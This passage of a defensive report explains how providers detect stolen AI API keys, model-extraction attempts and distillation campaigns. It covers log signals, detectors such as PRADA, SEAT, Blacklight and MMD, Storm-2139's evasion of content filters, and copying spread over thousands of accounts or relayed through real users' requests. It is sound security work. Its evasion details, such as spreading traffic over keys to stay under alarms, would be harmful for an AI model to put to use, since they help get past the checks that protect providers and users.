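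Thieves can easily fake the client software recorded in a log, but many do not. The sample entry in Brucato's article shows AWS's standard Python library running on Windows 10. The library alone would be unremarkable, but the insurer's claims software runs on Linux servers, so a call from Windows would be unusual.

AWS lets customers spread their requests over several regions to get more capacity, and CloudTrail then records the destination in a separate field, `inferenceRegion`. A detector that treats every new value in that field as a new location will raise false alarms when AWS reroutes requests. But thieves also have a reason to use several regions, because each region had its own limit in Brucato's calculation, so four regions allowed four times the traffic.

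The variety of permission errors is a better sign of an intruder than their number. When an administrator removes a permission that a program needs, the program may fail 500 times in an hour, always on the same action. An intruder exploring the system fails on many different actions. In the 2025 case, the failures included attempts to take on roles called "admin" and "Administrator", and attempts to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, one of which was numbered 123456789012.

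Spending is a late signal because the thief has to run up a bill before it appears. AWS's GuardDuty can compare the number of tokens used with the past average for the same identity or account. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* gives the resulting alert a default severity of "low", while its *GuardDuty IAM finding types* rates turning off Bedrock's logging "medium". Thieves sometimes ask to raise the account's limits, according to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, and such a request may give an earlier warning. Growing companies make the same request, but somebody at the company will know about a legitimate one.

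Adding these signals up, so that four weak ones count as a strong one, works badly because a single innocent cause can produce them all. A new developer on the first day of work will connect from an unfamiliar address with unfamiliar software, run into a few permission errors and list the available models. A score that treats these four signals as independent will badly overstate the danger. Testing can also raise a false alarm. Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* describes a trial of the product in July 2026 in which running several prompts triggered an alert for anomalous use of a model.

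New developers rarely check whether their prompts are being logged, and their network address does not change with every request. If it is still unclear whether the use is authorised, the quickest test is to ask the key's owner.

### What Elastic's "model theft" rule counts

The name of a rule can be misleading. Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* is a ready-made rule for Microsoft's service, and its description mentions theft and unauthorised duplication of models. The query itself does something narrower:

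1. Every 10 minutes, it searches the last 60 minutes of Azure OpenAI logs.
2. It keeps entries with the category "Audit" and the operation "ListKey", which records a request for the service's API keys.
3. It groups these entries by the Azure resource they concern, such as the insurer's claims model.
4. It raises an alert if a group has at least 100 entries, or if the longest response in it has a length of at least 1,000,000 (Elastic gives no unit).

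The rule therefore measures how often somebody fetches keys. It does not measure model theft or even heavy use of a model, because questions to the model do not create "ListKey" entries. Somebody who copied a model by asking it 50,000 questions would need to fetch the key at most once, and not at all if they had found it in published code. The length condition will rarely matter, because a list of keys is short.

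Harmless software can easily reach the other threshold, since a hundred requests an hour is one every 36 seconds. If the insurer's software fetched the key for every claim instead of keeping it in memory, a busy morning would set off the alarm. Elastic lists other innocent causes, including automated scripts, internal teams that evaluate models, scheduled updates and backups, and other Azure services that connect to the models. It advises users to make exceptions for the ones they know, but a thief who takes over an exempted script won't set off the alarm either.

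Grouping the entries by resource would also miss an intruder who fetched the keys of 80 different resources once each. This would produce 80 groups of one entry and no alert, although it is much more worrying than a script that requests the same key all day. It would be better to group the entries by caller and count the number of different resources. That would also help the analyst, since the present alert identifies the resource but not who requested its keys.

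### Storm-2139: the images came first

Microsoft discovered Storm-2139, the group that sold access to stolen Azure OpenAI accounts, because of the content the group's customers generated. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company found in late July 2024 that somebody was using Microsoft customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It learned that the keys were stolen only when it investigated.

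According to the complaint, classifiers on the service score prompts and images for harmful content, other software looks at how often and how severely a customer's requests break the rules, and authorised employees review what these systems flag. Microsoft does not specify which of them flagged the misuse in this case. Content monitoring catches only thieves who make forbidden content, and three of the users Microsoft sued had gained unlawful access but did not appear to have generated anything that broke its terms.

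The group's customers typed their prompts into a program called de3u, which needed no programming skill. It passed each prompt to a reverse proxy, which forwarded it to Microsoft with a stolen key. The proxy kept its own logs, including the text of prompts and the results of Microsoft's content filters. Microsoft alleges that the defendants' tools, which reported rejected prompts to the user, helped the defendants work out how to get around the filters.

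According to the complaint, it is still unknown how the group got all of its keys. Masada's statement for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, reports that the company revoked the group's access once it discovered the scheme. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, which allowed it to seize a website central to the operation.

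The seizure also produced evidence, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Members speculated in their chat channels about who the defendants were, some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members wrote to those lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in the United States to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and said it was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

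Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the unit's operations up to June 2026, credits the lawsuit with cutting off the group's income. It mentions no arrest or judgment in the case, although it reports arrests or prison sentences in two others.

### Three weeks on one stolen key

The three-week theft in Anthropic's 2026 report involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money to keep it private. They stole AI keys in several break-ins and used one of the keys to attack other organisations. Among other things, they broke into a French retail chain and probed an online identity company. The traffic from these attacks appeared to come from the key's owner.

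The thieves used the key for three weeks, but detection may have taken more or less time than that. Anthropic does not report who noticed the theft or when. The owner may have spotted it on the second day and been slow to replace the key, or the thieves may have stopped for other reasons. Either way, no control cut them off for three weeks. By comparison, the intruder in Sysdig's 2025 case became an administrator in only eight minutes.

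Anthropic describes a longer case, in which a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month in the spring of 2026. The activist's software searched publicly available containers (packaged programs) for keys, checked that they worked, and rotated its requests among them, so its traffic blended in with that of each key's owner.

A rough calculation shows why this works against a detector that looks only at volume. Suppose the insurer's key uses 2,000,000 tokens on an average day, with a standard deviation of 400,000, and an alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the average, or 3,200,000. A thief quietly adds 400,000 tokens a day. The total now crosses the line only when the insurer's own use is at least two standard deviations above average, which happens on about 2.3% of days if usage follows a normal distribution. The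 chance of 21 days without an alarm is

(1 − 0.023)²¹ ≈ 61%.

The insurer's bill rises by a fifth, which it could easily mistake for growth. With ten such keys, the thief could use 4,000,000 tokens a day. At least one of the ten owners would almost certainly receive an alert within the three weeks, but revoking that key would leave the other nine working.

Smaller thefts can be caught by checking where requests come from. The insurer's claims software runs on a few servers with known addresses, so a single request from anywhere else is suspicious, even if it adds little to the bill. This check needs no baseline of volume, and a thief can't defeat it by rotating among ten keys. However, the call log must include the network address, and somebody has to update the list of known addresses whenever the servers move.

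## Spotting one account that is copying or probing a model

A rival that copies a model through its own paid account passes every check on keys and addresses, because its key is valid and its requests come from its usual servers. Its bill may look like any busy customer's. Each request also looks harmless on its own, so the evidence has to come from many requests taken together.

Suppose the insurer trains a model that sorts claims by type and lets insurance brokers query it. A broker asks about the claims its clients make, so it sends many queries about windscreens and burst pipes and perhaps one a year about a stolen boat. A rival wants a copy that works on every type of claim, so it may spread its queries much more evenly across the types, or concentrate them on borderline cases where the model's answer changes. Either way, the distribution of its queries differs from a broker's, even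 though a broker could have sent any one of them.

Some detectors treat each query as a point, measure the distances between points and look for patterns that harmless traffic does not produce. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture.

### PRADA and SEAT

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, published what they believed was the first general detector of model extraction. Copiers at the time often had few real pictures, so they made more by altering the ones they had. Each alteration moved a picture by a controlled distance, and PRADA looks for the traces of that control:

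1. A client sends a picture, and the model labels it, for example as a stop sign.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new picture to the stored pictures from the same client with the same label. It records the smallest of these distances.
3. To save memory, it stores the new picture only if that smallest distance is large enough.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops extreme values and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
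5. If the test score falls below a threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

The distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, so Juuti and colleagues expected the same of honest queries. A copier's alterations instead pile up at a few distances. The test score, known as the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, is

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and aᵢ are fixed weights based on the values expected in a sorted sample from a bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve and lower when they bunch up.

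On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 gave no false positives. It caught two of the attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and a slower one after 5,560. Detection was harder on road signs, where a threshold of 0.87 gave no false positives but missed one of the four attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries, but also caused many false positives for an honest client, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it drives closer. These photos differ from each other by small steps, much like the queries of someone copying the model.

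The unit behind the false positive rate matters here too. Juuti and colleagues divided each honest client's traffic into chunks of 50 queries and counted a chunk as a false positive if it triggered any alarm. At a threshold of 0.90, the rate for road signs was 0.6% of chunks. A customer who sends 5,000 pictures a day sends 100 chunks, so the chance of at least one false alarm that day would be

1 − (1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%,

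if the chunks were independent.

An attacker who knew PRADA's threshold could avoid an alarm, but in the team's tests this took about three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Some later copying methods did not depend on altered pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several of them, including KnockoffNets, where the copier sends ordinary pictures from an unrelated collection. In one test, the copier sent pictures of clothes to a model that reads digits. The distances between these pictures looked normal enough, although no honest client would have sent them.

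SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts near-duplicate queries instead. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes its main component as a similarity encoder, which turns each query into an embedding. SEAT then compares the embeddings in pairs and flags an account with too many similar pairs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) gives SEAT's original false positive rate as under 0.05% of honest accounts across 13 image datasets. Attackers who adapted to SEAT needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

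Counting similar pairs works well only when copying makes up a large part of the traffic. A window of 1,500 queries contains 1,500 × 1,499 / 2, or about 1.12 million, pairs. Suppose that 1% of harmless pairs count as similar, and that a copier's queries are all similar to each other. If the copier sends 150 of the 1,500 queries, they form 11,175 similar pairs, and the share of similar pairs in the window rises from 1% to about 2%. Halving the copier's traffic to 75 queries cuts the number of those pairs by about three quarters, to 2,775, and the share rises to only 1.2%.

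### Many small changes to one picture

Near-duplicate queries are a more natural sign of a different attack, the search for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input with changes that a person would barely notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker without access to the model's weights can find one by repeatedly changing a picture slightly and checking the label. This usually takes thousands of queries, and most of them look almost the same.

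*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes a "stateful" detector, meaning one that stores each account's earlier queries. An encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers, which change little if the picture is slightly rotated or brightened. For each new picture, the detector averages the distances to the 50 nearest earlier pictures from the same account and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order.

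Both of the standard attacks tested always succeeded in the end. One took about 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, while the other took about 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Each set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. The detector clears its memory after each alarm and needs 50 earlier pictures before it can raise another, so it was detecting the attacks almost as soon as it could. If the provider closed the account at every alarm, the attack with fewer queries would use up 288 accounts.

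Closing accounts so quickly would also hurt honest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per picture, a customer who sent 10,000 varied pictures could expect ten false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

Comparing pictures directly is also slow. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, needed 23 minutes to compare one picture with a million earlier ones. Their detector, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

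1. It rounds the colour values in the picture, which removes very small changes.
2. It writes the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values (three per pixel) and so 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each run, mixed with a secret random value so that an attacker cannot predict the result.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps 50 from one end of the order as the fingerprint.
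5. It flags the picture if more than a set number of these hashes, such as 25, match the fingerprint of any earlier picture.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so most or all of the 50 hashes will usually stay the same. Two unrelated pictures share almost no hashes. Blacklight detected most of the attacks within two to six queries, and the slowest detection took no more than 40 on average. It searches the fingerprints from all accounts together, so an attacker gains little by moving to a new account. Splitting queries over many accounts is a bigger problem for detectors that check each account separately. The researchers suggest deleting the stored fingerprints every day or two to limit storage.

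Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that attackers have since weakened detectors of this kind by adapting to them. They also point out that frames from a security camera can look like an attack, because each frame is so similar to the last. They add a second check, on the model's answers. An attacker chooses each picture in response to the previous answer, which leaves a pattern over time that the camera's frames should lack. With this check, their detector found all the attack sequences in their tests and flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. At a 6% rate, a company with a thousand cameras would still get many false alarms.

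Li and colleagues designed Blacklight for images and left language to future work. Fingerprinting short passages of text in a similar way might well catch someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt. It would also flag the insurer's claims software, which starts every request with the same page of instructions.

### Comparing a whole window with harmless traffic

Someone copying a language model has little reason to send near-duplicate queries and may send thousands of different, sensible questions. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a whole window of traffic with past harmless traffic. They use an existing encoder to turn each query into an embedding, then measure how much the two sets of embeddings differ with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

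The calculation needs a measure of similarity between two queries, k(a, b). Liu and colleagues use a standard one,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two embeddings. The similarity is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number σ controls how quickly it falls. The researchers base σ on the typical distance between harmless queries and average the results for four different values, so that the detector does not depend on one choice.

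For m harmless queries x₁, …, xₘ and n queries y₁, …, yₙ from the window being tested, the score is

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first term is the average similarity between two different harmless queries, and the second is the same average for queries in the window. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a harmless query and one from the window. If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, the averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If queries in each set resemble each other more than they resemble the other set, the score is positive.

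In a toy example, each embedding is a single number instead of several hundred, and σ is 1. Three harmless queries are at 1, 2 and 4. One window has queries at 0, 3 and 5, and another has them at 5, 6 and 7.

| Window | Similarity within harmless set | Similarity within window | Similarity between the sets | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5 | 0.251 | 0.049 | 0.301 | 0.251 + 0.049 − 2 × 0.301 = −0.30 |
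| 5, 6, 7 | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.085 | 0.251 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.085 = 0.53 |

The window at 0, 3 and 5 is mixed in with the harmless queries, so its score doesn't indicate a difference. Chance can push the score below zero, especially with so few points. The window at 5, 6 and 7 is tightly packed and lies to one side of the harmless queries, so it scores much higher. The query at 5 appears in both windows, and an analyst could learn nothing from it alone.

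The detector also needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues set it from harmless traffic alone, so a provider doesn't need examples of attacks:

1. Draw two random batches of harmless queries and calculate the score between them.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the score that 95% of the results fall below. This is the threshold.
3. When a new window arrives, calculate its score against 20 harmless batches of the same size and average the results.
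4. Raise an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

In the tests, a 95% cutoff gave a false positive rate of 0.3% rather than 5%, probably because an average of 20 scores varies less than the single scores that set the threshold. When the researchers used one harmless batch instead of 20, the rate rose to 5.3%.

### What the detector found

The benchmark consists of 14 pairs, each with one set of copying queries and one set of normal queries. The copying queries come from four published extraction methods and include medical questions, reading tests in a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries include film reviews, news stories and medical questions that people asked a chatbot. Each window holds 1,500 queries. The copier sends all of them in some windows and as few as 75 (5%) in others.

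Liu and colleagues also adapted six older methods to the same data, and the table includes three of them. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of the harmless traffic, taking into account how that traffic is spread out.

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% copying | Detected at 10% copying | Detected at 100% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
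| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance detected more of the most diluted attacks, but with far more false alarms. If a provider checked 10,000 windows and ten of them contained 10% copying, MMD would find about nine of the ten and raise 30 false alarms, while Mahalanobis distance would find about eight and raise about 1,400.

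The older detectors did even worse in their original form. PRADA raised alarms on 51.6% of honest text streams and 49.0% of copying streams, so it did no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of copiers. One reason is that copying queries in text can be less alike than normal ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the adapted SEAT to raise an alarm for too few similar pairs as well as too many, its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, but its false positives nearly doubled.

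MMD's 93.7% detection rate at 10% copying is also an average over 14 pairs. The rate was above 99% for 12 of them, but only 61% and 51% for the other two. In both of those, the copier sent text derived from Wikipedia and the normal users asked reading-test questions also based on Wikipedia. At 5% copying, the detector caught 4% of the windows in these two pairs but every window in two others, including one where the copier sent Wikipedia text and the normal users sent film reviews. How well the detector works therefore depends heavily on how much the copier's subject matter differs from the normal users'.

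Detection also depends on the size of the window. In a test on five of the pairs, the detection rate at 5% copying was 74.4% with windows of 1,500 queries and 1.2% with windows of 100. An account that sends 100 queries a day would take 15 days to fill the larger window.

Liu and colleagues also tested a copier who chose queries to resemble normal traffic. Detection at 5% copying fell from 84% to 70%, but the copy was also less accurate. It judged 67% of film reviews correctly instead of 76%, and guessing would get about half right. This was only one task, and the researchers expect a more determined attacker could do better.

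### Customers who change, and customers who are merely unusual

The harmless windows in these tests came from the same collections as the harmless reference traffic. The researchers held back 20% of each collection for testing, so the detector had not seen those exact queries but had seen many like them. Real customers, however, change what they ask. After a storm, the insurer's traffic may switch from car accidents to damaged roofs within a day. MMD measures a difference in traffic but does not identify its cause. In the toy example, an honest customer who launched a new product and began to send queries at 5, 6 and 7 would get the same score as the copier, 0.53.

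Liu and colleagues list such changes as a limitation and recommend updating the reference traffic regularly, but they did not test how quickly the false positive rate rises without updates. A provider could test this on its own logs by setting the threshold on October's traffic and counting the alarms in November. Liu and colleagues ran all their tests offline on stored queries and left production traffic to future work.

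Honest customers with a narrow task may also trigger alarms. If the provider uses a mixture of all its customers' queries as the reference, almost every one of the insurer's windows will differ from it, because the insurer sends only claims. The same would happen to a hospital that summarises X-ray reports, or to a company that runs thousands of test questions through a model before buying access. The benchmark provides little evidence about such customers because it compares each set of normal queries only with a reference of the same kind, such as film reviews with other film reviews.

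The provider could instead build a separate reference for each customer from that customer's past queries. This would stop the constant alarms for the insurer, but like any learned baseline, it would fail for new accounts and for a rival that had been copying the model since its first day.

Even a small amount of copying in the reference does damage. Liu and colleagues added copying queries to the harmless reference traffic and set the threshold again:

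| Copying in the reference | Harmless windows flagged | Detected at 5% copying | Detected at 10% copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

With 10% copying in the reference, a window with 10% copying matches it perfectly and never triggers an alarm, while 94% of harmless windows do. A provider would probably notice that many false alarms. Having 1% copying in the reference is more worrying because the false positive rate does not change, while the detection rate for the most diluted attacks falls by half. Somebody therefore has to check the reference traffic before the detector learns from it. One option is to use only traffic from customers whose business the provider knows well, but then the reference will be less typical of other customers.

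A reasonable compromise would be to compare each account with both its own past and known customers in the same field. A hospital that differs from the average customer but resembles other hospitals is probably not copying the model. Liu and colleagues did not test this approach, and someone copying the model could still pose as a hospital.

### Attempts to learn about the training data

Some attackers want to learn about a model's training data rather than copy the model. In a membership inference attack, they test whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training data. Others try to make the model repeat its training text. Both attacks can expose private information and are hard to see in a log. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) notes that the service treats someone running a membership test as an ordinary user.

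Repeated queries might once have given these attackers away. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a classifier returned only a label, the best earlier membership tests needed around 6,000 queries, while its own method needs one. A single query isn't enough for a detector that looks for many similar queries, or for one that needs 1,500 queries to fill a window.

There is better evidence for a signal when the private records are in a document store that the model searches before it answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, observed that an ordinary question is moderately similar to many documents, while a membership test is extremely similar to one. Their detector, Mirabel, calculates the similarity between the query and every stored document. It sets the highest value aside and uses the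 average μ and standard deviation σ of the rest to estimate how high the top value should be by chance. With n documents, the threshold is

τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n).

The second term allows for the fact that the highest of many values will be well above average even when nothing is wrong. The third adds a safety margin. The researchers use c ≈ 2.97, which should give a false positive rate of 5% if the similarities follow a bell curve. For a store of 10,000 letters with an average similarity of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is

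0.40 + 0.05 × 4.29 + 2.97 × 0.05 / 4.29 ≈ 0.65.

A query with a similarity of 0.90 to one letter would be far above it.

Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on three collections of scientific and medical documents. It detected 93% to 100% of the queries from two fairly direct attacks. In one of these, the attacker quotes the first half of a document and asks the model for the rest. In a subtler attack, the attacker asks 30 natural-sounding questions about a document. Mirabel detected 71% to 84% of those queries, while a language model that classified queries by their wording detected less than 2%.

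Mirabel's false alarms are a serious weakness. On one medical collection, it caught every query that quoted half a document, but its 84.4% accuracy on a test split evenly between attacks and other queries implies that it also flagged about 31% of the others. If one query in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 310 false alarms for each real attack. For example, a claims handler who pastes a paragraph from an old letter to find the rest of it would look just like an attacker.

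This is tolerable with Mirabel because it leaves the suspicious document out of the search results instead of flagging the user as an attacker, and the model answers from the other documents. An attacker learns much less, but an honest user usually still gets a useful answer. On two sets of ordinary questions, leaving documents out reduced the share of correct answers from 27.2% to 25.3% and from 73.0% to 70.0%.

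These results apply to stored documents, not to a model's training data. A developer who still has the training data could compare queries with it in the same way, but Choi and colleagues did not test that. The experiments with PRADA, Blacklight and MMD did not include attempts to make a model repeat its training text either. The model's answers may be better evidence of such attempts than the prompts, since a long passage that matches a training file word for word is suspicious whatever the prompt was. The provider would need the training files and the text of the answers to check for matches. For customers with zero data retention, it would have to do this before discarding the text.

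## Copying campaigns run through thousands of accounts

A detector that flags an account only after 1,500 queries will miss a copier who sends 50 from each of 30 accounts. Using many accounts also raises the copier's total usage limit and lets the copying continue if the provider closes one. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants to copy Claude needs a false identity or somebody else's account.

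Most of the public evidence about such campaigns comes from the providers, which have published conclusions from their logs but not the logs themselves.

### The evidence from February 2026

The three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 had very different shares of the 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request and its answer): over 13 million for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and just over 150,000 for DeepSeek. Use per account also varied widely. The overall average was 670 exchanges, but Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged several thousand each.

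DeepSeek's total alone would not attract attention, since an honest customer sending 50,000 requests a day would match it in three days. But Anthropic found that the accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. It took this as a sign of load balancing, where one program shares out a queue of requests among the accounts. Such accounts tend to speed up together and stop together when the queue is empty.

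Unrelated customers also have busy hours in common, and many scheduled jobs start exactly on the hour, so two accounts both being active at ten in the morning doesn't show that they are connected. Accounts that start and stop in sync to the second, day after day, probably have the same operator. Accounts can also share a payment method for harmless reasons. A company may use one card for several departments' accounts, and an agency may pay for all its clients.

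Repeated prompts were another clue. According to Anthropic, variations of prompts like the data-analyst one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Commercial software can produce a similar pattern. If 500 insurers buy the same claims program, the provider will see 500 accounts whose requests all begin with the same page of instructions. The text after the instructions is a better way to tell copiers from ordinary customers, because the insurers' requests contain their own customers' claims, while a copier's contain tasks useful for training. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, which few businesses outside China would need.

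Timing, payments and prompts can show that accounts belong together, but they rarely identify the owner. To identify owners, Anthropic used network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request, apart from its text). It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched the metadata in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic did not publish which metadata fields matched. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

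Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The simultaneous move is better evidence of coordination than the speed of any one account. Honest customers also try new models, and some software automatically uses the latest one, but a business with working software usually tests a new model first, and a thousand unrelated businesses would not all finish their tests on the same day. Anthropic also found that the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans.

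Google and OpenAI made their own accusations the same month. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI told the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek had consistently tried to distil its models. OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity it saw to China and a little to Russia.

### The larger campaigns of summer 2026

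In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At its peak, it reached nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, a rate that would have equaled the total volume of the attack on Gemini in about 50 minutes.

Every request in Alibaba's copying operation contained the same prompt. Once an analyst finds such a prompt, a text search can find the rest of the traffic, at least until the operators change the wording.

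Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (relays that make traffic appear to come from household internet connections). When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Such a move can help defenders link the accounts. If one group stops sending requests and another starts sending the same kind in similar volume, the same operator probably runs both.

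Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competitors were using the same proxy networks. A provider that links an account to a proxy network therefore still does not know which of the network's customers sent a particular request.

The published figures for the number of accounts are hard to reconcile. According to Caixin Global, Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report gives the number of accounts in the first pool but not in the second. The figures may cover different periods, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

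Dividing Anthropic's totals by the number of accounts shows how much the campaigns differed.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

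These are rough averages, and the accounts may also have carried other customers' requests. An account at Alibaba's peak rate would fill the 1,500-query window from Liu and colleagues' tests in less than two days, while one of Moonshot's relay accounts would take almost nine months.

### Requests relayed from real users

Moonshot's accounts were so quiet because they were forwarding requests from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some Kimi users' requests to Claude without telling them, then showed them Claude's answers. It saved at least some of these exchanges and used them for training. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

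DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own models and later sent the saved conversations through Claude to produce training material.

Relayed requests defeat most of the detectors that compare a single account with harmless traffic, because they *are* harmless traffic, written by programmers and office workers who want their questions answered. They contain typing errors and changes of subject, and those that Anthropic saw came in at least a dozen languages. When the relay works live, the requests also follow the users' working day. (Xiaomi's saved conversations need not have, since a company can replay those at any hour.)

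A provider also can't treat forwarding as suspicious in itself. Any company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model forwards its users' questions, and the insurer's claims software does so all day. The provider would have to notice that the account's registration or payment details are false, or that its users don't fit its stated business. Anthropic found that the requests DeepSeek relayed included work on a case-management system for a Chinese police department and live credentials for a Russian government database. It would be odd for one small software firm in Singapore to handle both. But with six requests a day from each account, an analyst would probably have to group the accounts to notice the mismatch.

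This kind of check also intrudes on privacy, because a provider that reads the text to expose the relay also reads the private information in it. The relayed text included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom probably had no idea that Anthropic was receiving it.

A copier can also avoid sending requests by buying conversations that intermediaries have saved. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, did this. Anthropic's log would then contain only the original users' requests, and nothing in their wording or timing would point to SenseTime, though Anthropic might still find the intermediary.

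According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax or any other Chinese company, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training material. That is plausible, but reselling popular foreign models could also be a business in its own right. Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, provides independent evidence of a market for such access. He found a seller in a Chinese-language Telegram channel who offered Claude at six cents on the dollar, though the price list does not identify the buyers.

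### The warning signs in the US government's advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published advice on detecting these campaigns, titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberInsider lists the main signs that the agencies want providers to monitor, all of which also occur in honest use.

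The first sign is heavy use of a cheap plan. Consumer subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, while API customers pay by the token, so a provider can calculate

ratio = value of the tokens used, at API prices / subscription price.

If an account on a $200 plan uses 1.2 billion tokens in a month and the API price averages $5 per million, the tokens are worth $6,000 and the ratio of their value to the plan's price is 30. The agencies report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would produce high ratios. A single programmer who leaves several coding agents running all day would also produce a high ratio. Flat-rate plans attract such customers, so the ratio is more useful for choosing which accounts to examine than for deciding which to close.

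Another sign is a new account that reaches its maximum usage immediately. Most customers start with a few experiments, whereas a proxy network that has lost an account needs the replacement to run at full speed. A company that switches providers can show the same pattern, because it arrives with finished software and a full workload.

Round-the-clock activity suggests that a program is using the account or that several people share it. On an API account, this is weak evidence of copying, because businesses run batch jobs overnight and support desks serve customers in several time zones. It is more suspicious on a personal subscription, though the subscriber may have left an agent running overnight to finish a long task.

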